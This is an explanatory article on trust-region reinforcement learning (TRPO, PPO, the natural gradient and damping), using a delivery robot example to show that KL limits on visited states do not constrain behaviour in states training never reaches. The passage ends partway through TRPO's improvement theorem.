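# Trust regions in reinforcement learning and behaviour in states that training does not visit

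## What is a trust region, and which states does it look at?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and collects rewards, and a training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. A trust region is the set of new behaviours close enough to the old one for the algorithm to accept in a single update. The idea was used in optimisation before it was applied to reinforcement learning. The slides of UT Austin's *Trust-Region Policy Optimization* explain that the general method restricts the search to the region where a simplified model approximates the real problem well.

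Two methods made trust regions standard in reinforcement learning. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which sets an explicit limit on each update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which replaces the explicit limit with clipping, a technique that takes less computation. Most reinforcement learning on large language models now uses PPO or one of its variants.

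### A delivery robot

A robot carries parcels from a depot to offices in one building. At every step it is in some *state*, which includes its position, its speed and whether the door ahead is open. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts any information available for the decision as state. The robot then takes an *action*, such as entering the corridor or calling the lift. Its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$ (its adjustable numbers), and $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

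The robot earns a reward of 1 when a parcel arrives. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a trip, with each reward multiplied by the *discount factor* $\gamma$ for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delivery five steps away is worth $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ now, and a delivery ten steps away about 0.35. Suppose the corridor takes five steps from a junction and the lift takes ten, and the policy picks each half the time. The junction is then worth 0.47 on average. The *advantage* of an action is how much more it is worth than this average, so the corridor's advantage is +0.12 and the lift's is −0.12. A policy-gradient method moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return, so it will make the corridor more likely.

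The last basic term is the *visitation distribution*, which records how often each state occurs when a given policy acts in the training environment, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

If every trip passes the junction exactly once, two steps after the start, the junction has a weight of $0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.081$. A shut fire door that the robot meets on one trip in a thousand, also two steps after the start, has a weight of 0.000081. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one. The TRPO paper leaves it out, which only changes the scale. The distribution depends on the policy as well as the building, so if the robot never takes the lift, the inside of the lift has weight zero.

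### The same terms for a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and its action is the next token. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) describes an environment that only draws a prompt at the start and then appends each chosen token to the text.

Discounting usually disappears. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, treat a response as a finite sequence that earns one reward at the end, with $\gamma = 1$. The visitation distribution then becomes a plain product. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the state made up of prompt $x$ and the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_k$ the weight

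$$P(x)\;\pi(y_1|x)\;\pi(y_2|x,y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi(y_k|x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}),$$

the probability of the prompt times the probability of every token since.

Such products shrink quickly. After twenty tokens that each had a probability of one half, a text has about a millionth of the weight of its prompt. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the number of states as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the context length, which is about $10^{4699}$ for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context of 1,000 tokens. Unlike the robot, which returns to the same junction on every trip, a language model hardly ever reaches the same long text twice, so nearly all of its states are missing from any batch of training data.

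### How far has a policy moved?

To limit a change one has to measure it. Two measures recur throughout the subject, and both compare the action probabilities of two policies in one state. *Total variation* (TV) is half the summed absolute difference, which equals the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* averages the logarithm of the probability ratio:

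$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Suppose an update turns the robot's 50–50 choice at the junction into 80–20 in favour of the corridor. Then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3,$$

$$\mathrm{KL} = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} \approx -0.235 + 0.458 = 0.223 \text{ nats},$$

where the nat is the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. Both measures are zero when the distributions are equal. KL is not symmetric: with the new policy in first place the same pair gives 0.193. TRPO puts the old policy first.

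Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}/2$, relates the two. In the example, $\mathrm{TV}^2$ is 0.09 and $\mathrm{KL}/2$ is 0.112. A limit on KL also limits TV, so theorems about TV apply to algorithms that limit KL. (The TRPO paper uses the weaker form $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$.) TV can never exceed 1, so the inequality gives no information once KL reaches 2, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points out. A limit on TV does not limit KL. If the old policy gives an action a probability of 0.01 and the new policy rules it out, TV is 0.01 and KL is infinite.

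In practice the limits are small. Schulman and colleagues used 0.01 nats in their robot-locomotion experiments with TRPO, and OpenAI's *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, a page of documentation for its teaching code, suggests values such as 0.01 or 0.05. In a single two-way choice, a limit of 0.01 nats allows a shift from 50–50 to about 57–43, and 0.05 nats allows a shift to about 65–35. The step to 80–20 would far exceed either limit if the junction were the only state that counted.

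### Why an update needs a limit

The trips from which the algorithm learns are trips that the old policy made. To judge a candidate policy without running it, the algorithm uses a *surrogate objective*, an estimate of the gain in return that takes the new policy's action probabilities but keeps the old policy's visitation distribution and the old policy's advantages:

$$\text{estimated gain} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

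Both retained quantities go out of date as soon as the policy changes. The new policy will reach some states more often and others less, and each advantage rests on the assumption that the robot returns to its old behaviour after this one action.

The surrogate can predict an improvement when the new policy is actually worse. Suppose the robot has nearly always driven slowly, both in the corridor and on the ramp at its end, with just enough faster attempts to measure their effect. Driving fast in only one of the two places raises the return by 0.1. Driving fast in both tips the robot over and lowers the return by 5, but hardly any trip in the data includes both. Let the new policy drive fast with probability $\alpha$ in each place, independently. Ignoring discounting, the surrogate predicts a gain of about $0.2\alpha$, while the true gain is $0.2\alpha - 5.2\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 0.01$,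 the predicted gain is 0.002 and the true gain is about 0.0015. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.02, but the return falls by about 0.03.

The surrogate and the true return have the same value and slope at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises one also raises the other. Schulman and colleagues note that this does not determine how big a step to take. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out a special case. They mixed the old policy with a share $\alpha$ of a new policy that picks actions with large advantages. If the new policy's average advantage is positive, the return improves for small $\alpha$, even if the new policy chooses worse actions in some states, but it can fall sharply after a full switch ($\alpha = 1$). TRPO's improvement theorem extends this reasoning to policies in general.

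A network's output can be very sensitive to some parameters and barely sensitive to others, so keeping changes to $\theta$ small is not enough of a safeguard. OpenAI warns that seemingly small differences in parameters can make very large differences in performance, so one bad step can collapse the policy. Trust-region methods therefore measure the change in action probabilities. The natural policy gradient does this with the Fisher matrix, which gives, to second order, the average KL that a small parameter change causes.

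When PPO trains a language model, it makes several passes over each batch, so by the last pass the policy is learning from text that a noticeably different policy wrote. Qi and colleagues also describe a mismatch that exists before any update, because the software that generates the text and the software that trains the model can compute different token probabilities from the same parameters.

### Visited, rare and deployment-only states

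An algorithm can check a limit only in states it has data for. A *visited state* occurs in the batch of experience used for an update. A *rare state* is one the policy can reach in training but reaches so rarely that most batches don't include it. A *deployment-only state* can occur in deployment but not in the training environment. Any state missing from the batch is *unvisited*.

The robot has a one in a thousand chance of meeting the shut fire door on each trip, so a batch of 200 trips misses it 82% of the time. Over 10,000 trips, the robot should meet it about ten times, and the chance of never meeting it is below one in 20,000. More sampling eventually reaches a rare state like this one, but it can't reach a state that occurs only in deployment. If the robot is sold to a hospital with automatic glass doors, and the training building has none, more trips around that building won't help,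 and somebody has to change the training environment.

In a language model, the prompt usually determines whether a state has zero weight. If training never draws a certain prompt, then $P(x) = 0$, and every state that begins with that prompt has zero weight, whatever probabilities the model gives to the tokens that follow. An unusual continuation of a training prompt may have a tiny weight, but it is not zero, and a long enough run would sample it.

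*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) separates the same two problems in testing. Evaluations use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day, so tests can miss a failure through scale alone, even if test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Tests can also miss failures because the two distributions differ. The paper's method addresses the problem of scale. It uses the probabilities with which test queries elicit a bad output to extrapolate to the worst query in a much larger sample. Going from 900 queries to 90,000, its forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. The extrapolation assumes that test and deployment queries share one distribution, so it can estimate the risk from rare queries missing from the test sample, but not from kinds of query that the test distribution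 excludes.

Even a state that a policy would eventually visit can take a very long time to reach, however. Kakade and Langford give the example of a chain of 50 states with the goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that picks actions at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to get there, so no practical batch will contain the goal, even though the training environment does. They also show that training can make a state rare even if it was visited early on. In a two-state problem, ordinary policy-gradient learning in the first state made the policy stay there more and more. The share of time spent in the second state fell from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-7}$, which all but stopped learning there.

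### The problem

As TRPO's algorithm computes it, the limit on an update is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s_n)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|s_n)\big) \le \delta,$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the states in the batch and $\delta$ is the allowance, say 0.01. This is an average over sampled states, and a state outside the sample adds no term to it. The update itself, however, changes $\theta$, and the same $\theta$ determines what the robot does everywhere: at the junction, at the shut fire door and in front of the hospital's glass doors. The algorithm measures a change in one set of states and makes it in all of them.

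Behaviour in the other states may change a little or a lot, because the constraint does not limit it there. The formula is enough to show that there is no limit, but showing that behaviour changes much requires evidence about a particular network and update. Suppose that before an update the robot would stop at a glass door half the time. Afterwards it might stop 50%, 57% or 99% of the time, and the sum above would be the same in each case. If the policy were a lookup table with separate parameters for each state, a plain gradient step on the batch would leave the entry for the glass door unchanged. A neural network shares parameters across states, so the same step can change what the robot does at the door. The size of that change depends on the network and the data, and cannot be inferred from a small KL in the batch.

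## What does the natural gradient hold fixed?

The natural policy gradient is the simplest trust-region method, and TRPO starts from its step. That step has a short formula, so for a small policy one can work out by hand what happens in every state, including those that training never visits. Kakade (2001) brought the method to reinforcement learning in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, adapting it from Shun-ichi Amari, who developed natural gradients in the 1990s for neural networks and for separating mixed signals.

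What the method holds to a chosen value is the average KL over visited states, or more exactly a quadratic approximation to it.

### Deriving the step

An update adds a vector $\Delta$ to the parameters $\theta$. If $\Delta$ is small, the gain that the surrogate objective predicts is close to $g^\top\Delta$, where $g$ is the ordinary policy gradient:

$$g = \sum_s \rho(s)\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\psi(s,a)\,A(s,a), \qquad \psi(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a|s).$$

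The vector $\psi(s,a)$ has one entry per parameter, which gives the effect of that parameter on the log-probability of action $a$ in state $s$. (The constant $1/(1-\gamma)$ only changes the scale of $g$, so it can go.)

The cost of the update is the KL divergence it causes. In a single state, the KL is zero at $\Delta = 0$ and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term there. The leading term is quadratic:

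$$\mathrm{KL}_s \approx \tfrac12 \Delta^\top F_s\,\Delta, \qquad F_s = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\psi(s,a)\,\psi(s,a)^\top.$$

$F_s$ is the Fisher matrix of state $s$. Kakade averages these matrices over the states that the policy visits, $F = \sum_s \rho(s)F_s$. His paper deals with long-run average reward, so his weights are long-run visit frequencies, whereas the discounted setting uses the visitation distribution. The problem is then to

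$$\text{maximise } g^\top\Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta \le \delta.$$

At the best point, the slope of the gain is proportional to the slope of the cost, so $g = \mu F\Delta$ for some number $\mu$, and $\Delta$ is a multiple of $F^{-1}g$. Spending the whole allowance $\delta$ fixes the multiple:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1} g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

The vector $F^{-1}g$ is the natural gradient. Kakade set the length of the step in this direction with a learning rate. Setting the length with an explicit $\delta$ instead gives a trust-region method.

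Kakade conceded that metrics other than the average of the per-state matrices were possible. Bagnell and Schneider (2003), in *Covariant Policy Search*, derived a metric from the distribution over whole paths (sequences of states and actions). Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal (2003), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning Paradigms for Motor Control*, argued that Kakade's average is the true Fisher matrix of the problem. The probability of a path is a product of action probabilities and environment probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$. The gradient of its logarithm is therefore the sum of the $\psi$ vectors along the path. Squaring this sum and averaging over paths removes the cross terms, because $\psi$ averages to zero in every state, and leaves the sum of the per-state matrices over the states on the path. This is a good justification for the average, but it doesn't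 extend the limit to any new states, because a state that lies on no path adds nothing to the path version either.

### Three states

Written out, the cost of a step is

$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta = \tfrac12\sum_s\rho(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\big(\psi(s,a)\cdot\Delta\big)^2.$$

The term being squared is, to first order, the change in an action's log-probability. If moving in some direction in parameter space hardly changes these log-probabilities in visited states, a large parameter change in that direction has almost no length under the Fisher metric, even if it greatly changes behaviour in a state with $\rho(s) = 0$.

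Take a robot with two actions, where action 1 is to stop and action 2 is to drive on. Two numbers $\varphi(s)$, called features, describe each state. The first is 1 if the robot sees the line painted on the floors of the training building, and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of the camera image that consists of glass. The policy is

$$P(\text{action 1}\,|\,s) = \sigma(\theta\cdot\varphi(s)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

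where the number $z = \theta\cdot\varphi(s)$ is the *logit*. With $\theta = 0$, the robot stops half the time everywhere. The three states are:

- A, a plain corridor, with $\varphi = (1, 0)$
- B, a corridor with a small window, with $\varphi = (1, 0.1)$
- U, a glass door in a hospital, with $\varphi = (0, 1)$.

The robot visits A and B equally often in training and never visits U. The two actions are equally good in A, but stopping is slightly better in B, with an advantage of $+0.1$ against $-0.1$ for driving on.

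For this policy $F_s = p(1-p)\,\varphi\varphi^\top$, where $p$ is the probability of stopping, so $p(1-p) = 0.25$ in every state. Averaging over A and B gives

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.0125\\ 0.0125 & 0.00125\end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \begin{pmatrix}0.025\\0.0025\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second diagonal entry of $F$ is 200 times smaller than the first, because the second parameter has no effect in A and a weak one in B. Solving $Fw = g$ gives the natural gradient $w = (0, 2)$. Since $g^\top w = 0.005$, an allowance of $\delta = 0.01$ makes the multiple $\sqrt{0.02/0.005} = 2$, and the step is

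$$\Delta = (0, 4).$$

The logit in A doesn't change. In B it changes by 0.4, and the probability of stopping rises from 0.50 to 0.60. In U it changes by 4, and the probability of stopping rises from 0.50 to 0.98. When the old probability is one half, the exact KL for a logit change $z$ is $\ln\cosh(z/2)$. This gives 0.0199 nats in B and 1.33 nats in U, about 130 times $\delta$. The average over A and B is 0.0099, so the step is within the limit under both the exact KL and its quadratic approximation. Measuring the KL more accurately in the visited states would therefore not have prevented the change in U.

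The ordinary gradient has direction $(1, 0.1)$, and scaling it to the same average KL gives $\Delta = (0.281, 0.028)$. The logits in A and B both move by about 0.28, while the logit in U moves by 0.03, which raises the probability of stopping in U from 0.50 to 0.51. Both this step and the natural gradient step lie in the trust region, which doesn't constrain U, but the natural gradient step changes the policy in U much more.

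The natural gradient changes U more than the ordinary gradient does because it finds a step with a larger predicted gain, 0.0100 against 0.0071. Only changes in B produce any gain, so the best use of the allowance is to change B and leave A alone. The second parameter separates the two states, but it acts weakly in B, so it has to move a long way.

U is deliberately extreme, with a second feature ten times B's. The step changes any state's logit by four times the state's share of glass, so the logit of a corridor with half as much glass as B would change by 0.2. That would be no cause for concern, even if the robot had never been there. The change in U isn't necessarily bad either, because stopping at a glass door may be the right thing to do, but the data contain no evidence either way.

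### The step as a regression

Kakade proved a result that explains where the number for U comes from. Suppose one tries to predict advantages with a linear function of $\psi$, called the *compatible features* of the policy. The prediction is $f(s,a) = w\cdot\psi(s,a)$, and $w$ minimises the squared error over the old policy's data:

$$\sum_s\rho(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\big(w\cdot\psi(s,a) - A(s,a)\big)^2.$$

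Setting the derivative to zero gives $Fw = g$, so the best-fitting weights are the natural gradient. Kakade fitted the full value of each action instead of its advantage. This doesn't change $w$, because $\psi$ averages to zero in each state and so can't represent the part of the value that all actions share. Peters and colleagues point out that the fitted function is therefore an advantage function.

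In the example, $\psi$ is $0.5\varphi$ for stopping and $-0.5\varphi$ for driving on. The weights must satisfy $0.5\,w\cdot(1,0) = 0$ in A and $0.5\,w\cdot(1,0.1) = 0.1$ in B. The solution is $(0, 2)$, as before, and it fits both states exactly.

A fitted function also gives predictions where there are no data. In U, the predicted advantage of stopping is $0.5\times 2 = 1$, ten times the largest advantage that the robot ever measured. The regression has found that a 10% share of glass goes with an advantage of 0.1, and a straight line through that finding gives 1 at 100%. Kakade's third theorem shows how such predictions become behaviour. After a natural-gradient step with multiple $\alpha$,

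$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\big(1+\alpha f(s,a)\big) + O(\alpha^2),$$

and the theorem doesn't require the policy to have visited $s$. With $\alpha = 2$, the formula gives a probability of stopping of 0.60 in B, which is almost exactly right. In U it gives 1.5, which isn't a probability at all. So the step is small enough for the first-order theory in the states that count towards the limit, and much too large for it in U.

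A longer step takes the extrapolation further. Kakade's second theorem covers policies in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\varphi(s,a)}$, a family that includes the robot's. As the step grows without limit, such a policy tends towards choosing the action with the highest fitted value in every state. Kakade presents this as a strength, since the ordinary gradient moves only towards a better action, not necessarily the best one. In his experiments with the game Tetris, the natural gradient improved the score far faster than the ordinary gradient. However, the theorem concerns the best action according to the fit, which may be wrong in a state without data.

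### Directions that cost nothing at all

A nearly free direction lets U's logit move by 4. Along a completely free direction, the constraint allows a move of any size, but the gradient is also zero, so the move gives no first-order improvement in the objective.

Suppose $v^\top F v = 0$. This is a weighted sum of squares, so $\psi(s,a)\cdot v$ must be zero for every action that the policy takes with positive probability in every visited state. Each term of $g\cdot v$ contains one of these products, so $g\cdot v = 0$ too. More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

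$$(g\cdot v)^2 \le (v^\top F v)\;\mathbb{E}[A^2],$$

where the expectation runs over the old policy's states and actions. As the Fisher value $v^\top Fv$ of a direction shrinks, the gradient along it must shrink as well, but only as fast as the square root. The natural gradient divides by the Fisher value itself. Along a direction of unit length whose Fisher value is a small eigenvalue $\kappa$ of $F$, the component of $F^{-1}g$ can therefore be as large as $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]/\kappa}$, which grows without limit as $\kappa$ approaches zero. At zero the formula no longer applies.

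The robot example shows the jump if we let the share of glass in B be $\epsilon$ instead of 0.1. The natural step is then $(0, 0.4/\epsilon)$, so U's logit moves by 4 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and by 40 at $\epsilon = 0.01$. At $\epsilon = 0$, the policy can't distinguish A from B, the second parameter has no effect in training, and both $g$ and $F$ are zero along it. The first parameter then moves by 0.28, but any value of the second would satisfy the constraint and give the same gain, so the optimisation problem has no unique solution.

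The usual way to choose among these solutions is to use the pseudoinverse, a substitute for $F^{-1}$ that exists even if $F$ has no inverse. *Advanced Policies* (Lee, 2020) shows that adding a free vector to the step changes nothing, to first order, for the actions and states that have nonzero weight, and that the pseudoinverse picks the shortest of the equivalent steps. With the pseudoinverse, U's logit doesn't move, so the danger lies in directions that change the policy only slightly at the visited states. This argument assumes that $g$ and $F$ come from the same states. If an algorithm estimates $F$ from a subsample, as TRPO may do to save computation, a direction can look free even though the gradient along it isn't zero.

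### Rare states with their own parameters

The robot's policy uses the same two parameters in every state, so the change in B also changed the policy in U. The natural gradient can also make large changes in seldom-visited states when the policy is a lookup table, which has separate parameters for each state.

Let each pair of state and action have its own logit. The part of $g$ that belongs to state $s$ is proportional to $\rho(s)$, since the state contributes to the return only as often as it occurs. The block of $F$ for the same state is proportional to $\rho(s)$ as well. Dividing one by the other cancels the weight. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the result as

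$$\theta_{\text{new}}(s,a) = \theta_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,A(s,a),$$

with $\eta$ as the learning rate. The visitation distribution has dropped out, so a state that occurs once in ten thousand trips changes as much as one that occurs on every trip, if the advantages are equal.

In the two-state problem where ordinary learning let the visits to one state fall to a share of $10^{-7}$, Kakade found that the natural gradient reached the best policy about $10^7$ times sooner, because learning in the neglected state never slowed down. The drawback is that the limit barely restricts how much the policy changes in a rare state. Suppose advantages are ten times as large at the shut fire door (weight 0.000081) as at the junction (weight 0.081). A step that moves the junction's logit by 0.4 then moves the door's by 4. If the robot chose between two actions with equal probability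 in both places, the door's KL is again 1.33, but its weighted contribution to the average is only 0.0001, a fifteenth of the junction's. This would be a good update if the advantages were exact, but the robot may have met the door only once in the batch, and a single noisy outcome then produces a full-sized change.

If the weight is exactly zero, it doesn't cancel, because the division is zero by zero. The 2019 paper excludes states that the policy can't reach, and the pseudoinverse leaves their entries unchanged. Large changes in states that occur only in deployment therefore need shared parameters, though rare states can change that much without them.

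Rare events can also make the quadratic approximation fail, even on the distribution where the limit applies. Bhattacharjee, Campbell and Shome (2026), in *The cost of useful natural gradient updates*, construct a distribution over four outcomes, which can represent four actions in a single state. The best outcome has a probability of about one in a billion, and the KL of the update is limited to 0.1 nats. The rare outcome contributes almost nothing to the Fisher matrix, so the formula for the step length gives about 2,900, while the longest step that stays within the limit is about 6. At 2,900 the KL is roughly 8,600 nats, because the weight of the rare outcome grows exponentially with the step while its share of the Fisher matrix depends only on its initial probability.

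Computing the actual KL before accepting a step, as TRPO's line search does on its batch, can catch this error, but it requires knowing the probabilities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the probabilities can be learned only from samples, any procedure needs about as many samples to find a good step length as to estimate the rare probability itself. The hospital door is a different problem, because the exact KL in the visited states is 0.0099 and even a perfect line search would accept the step.

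### Damping

Practical implementations rarely use $F^{-1}$ itself. They add a small number $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $F$ and use $(F+\lambda I)^{-1}g$, which is called *damping*. Kakade added about $10^{-3}$ because $F$ approaches a singular matrix, which has no inverse, as a policy becomes deterministic. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) recommends damping because the quadratic approximation is only reliable near the current parameters. Damping also strongly affects behaviour in unvisited states, although neither source uses it for that purpose.

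With $\lambda = 0.1$, the robot's direction changes from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0.225)$. Rescaling it until $\frac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, computed with the undamped $F$, is again 0.01 gives $\Delta = (0.280, 0.063)$, so U's logit moves by 0.06 instead of 4. The table compares several amounts of damping at the same $\delta$.

| Step | Logit change in A | in B | in U | P(stop) in U | KL in U (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
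| Natural gradient | 0 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 0.98 | 1.33 |
| Damping 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 2.04 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Damping 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.016 |
| Damping 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.0005 |
| Ordinary gradient | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.0001 |

With the amount of damping that Kakade used, the KL in U is still 45 times $\delta$. With a hundred times as much damping, the KL is a twentieth of $\delta$, but the step is almost the ordinary gradient and has lost nearly all of the extra gain. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) describes the same effect more generally. Heavy damping wipes out the directions with small eigenvalues and turns the method towards plain gradient descent.

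All five steps use the same KL allowance, so the allowance can't explain why U changes less in the lower rows. Damping is equivalent to adding a second penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$, which depends on how far the parameters move and not on any state, so it also limits the change at U. For this policy, the change in a state's logit is at most $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ times the length of its feature vector, and the KL is at most one eighth of the square of that change. The step with damping 0.1 has length 0.287, so the KL is at most 0.0103 in any state whose feature vector has length 1, visited or not. The same calculation for the undamped step gives a bound of 2. There is no such simple bound for a deep network, because an update to its earlier layers also changes the features.

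How well the restraint works depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose an engineer records the share of glass in tenths, so that B becomes $(1, 1)$ and U becomes $(0, 10)$. Dividing the second parameter by ten keeps every action probability the same, and the undamped natural gradient still moves U's logit by 4. But with damping of 0.1, U's logit now moves by 2.6 instead of 0.06, and with the ordinary gradient it moves by 1.8 instead of 0.03. These two methods seemed to protect the hospital door because the glass feature happened to be on a scale where a given change in the logits required a large change in its parameter.

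Kakade proposed the natural gradient mainly to avoid such accidents. In a simple control problem, he rescaled the parameters by factors of ten, and the natural gradient reached a good score about a thousand times faster than the ordinary one. His natural-gradient curves still differed somewhat between scalings, which he attributed to weighting $F$ by state visits. Damping is a more likely cause, because the effect of the $10^{-3}$ he added to $F$ depends directly on the units of the policy's parameters, and visit frequencies do not.

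In practice, people choose $\lambda$ by how well training goes. *Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (2026) compares values of 0.1, 1 and 10 on three simulated robot tasks. Too much damping slowed learning, too little made the updates noisy, and a middle value worked best on average. Someone who tunes $\lambda$ this way also sets how far the policy can move at a glass door, without measuring that movement.

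## What does TRPO's improvement guarantee promise?

The natural gradient limits the average divergence between the old and new policies over visited states, so the hospital's glass door doesn't count towards the limit. TRPO's theory looks stricter because its central theorem uses the largest divergence over all states, which would include the door, to derive a lower bound on the new policy's return. Whether this protects behaviour at the door depends on the theorem's assumptions and conclusion.

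### An exact formula for the change in return

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in the training environment. Kakade and Langford proved an identity, known as the performance-difference identity, that holds for any two policies, however different:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \rho_{\text{new}}(s)\,\bar A(s), \qquad \bar A(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a).$$

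$\bar A(s)$ is the old policy's advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. It measures how much the robot gains if it uses the new policy for one action in state $s$ and then returns to the old one.

For the proof, let $V(s)$ be the old policy's expected return from state $s$. On average, the advantage of a step is the reward, plus $\gamma$ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. When we add up the discounted advantages along a trip of the new policy, every value is added once and subtracted once, except the value of the starting state, which is only subtracted. This leaves the return of the trip minus the starting value, and its average over trips is $J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}})$.

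The robot that could drive fast in the corridor and on the ramp shows the identity at work. The old policy drives slowly everywhere, and the new one drives fast with probability $\alpha$ in each place. Driving fast has an advantage of 0.1 in the corridor, and also on the ramp if the robot arrives there slowly. If it arrives fast, it has already gained 0.1, and driving fast again takes it to −5, so the advantage is −5.1. The new policy arrives fast with probability $\alpha$, and the identity gives

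$$0.1\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,0.1\alpha - \alpha\,(5.1\alpha) = 0.2\alpha - 5.2\alpha^2,$$

which is the true gain. The surrogate objective differs from the identity in one symbol, since it has $\rho_{\text{old}}$ in place of $\rho_{\text{new}}$. The old policy never arrives at the ramp fast, so this state has zero weight, and the surrogate predicts $0.2\alpha$.

If $\bar A(s)$ is non-negative in every state, the return can't fall, whichever states the new policy visits. Schulman and colleagues point out that an algorithm working with estimates can hardly avoid some states where $\bar A(s)$ is negative. The new policy may visit those states more often, so a guarantee has to bound the error from using the old policy's visitation distribution.

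### Kakade and Langford's bound for mixtures

Kakade and Langford derived such a bound for their mixtures, which take each action from another policy $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and from the old policy otherwise.

Let $L(\pi_{\text{new}})$ be the old return plus the gain that the surrogate predicts. Their theorem is

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{2\epsilon'\gamma}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}\,\alpha^2,$$

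where $\epsilon'$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average advantage of $\pi'$. The predicted gain is proportional to $\alpha$ and the penalty is roughly proportional to $\alpha^2$, which explains why a small enough share of a policy with a positive average advantage helps. Kakade and Langford report that a two-state example attains the bound for every $\alpha$, although they don't print it.

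Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, uses the theorem directly. It looks for a policy $\pi'$ that mostly picks actions with large advantages, estimates the average advantage $\mathbb{A}$ of this policy from samples, stops if $\mathbb{A}$ is small, and otherwise mixes in a share

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R}.$$

$R$ is the largest possible reward, and returns and advantages are rescaled so that returns lie between 0 and $R$. With exact estimates, each update then adds at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$ to the return. The return can't exceed $R$, so the process has to end. Kakade and Langford show that it ends after at most 7,200 rounds if the search for $\pi'$ is accurate to within $0.1R$.

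The formula gives tiny shares. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and an average advantage of $0.1R$, $\alpha = 0.00025$, so the robot would follow the better policy in one action out of 4,000.

### TRPO's theorem

A neural network can't easily represent a mixture of two networks, and an ordinary parameter update doesn't produce one. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any pair of policies by replacing the mixing share with the largest total variation between them. Their Theorem 1 states that

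$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2, \qquad \alpha = \max_s \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s), \pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Because $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \mathrm{KL}$, the same holds with KL:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

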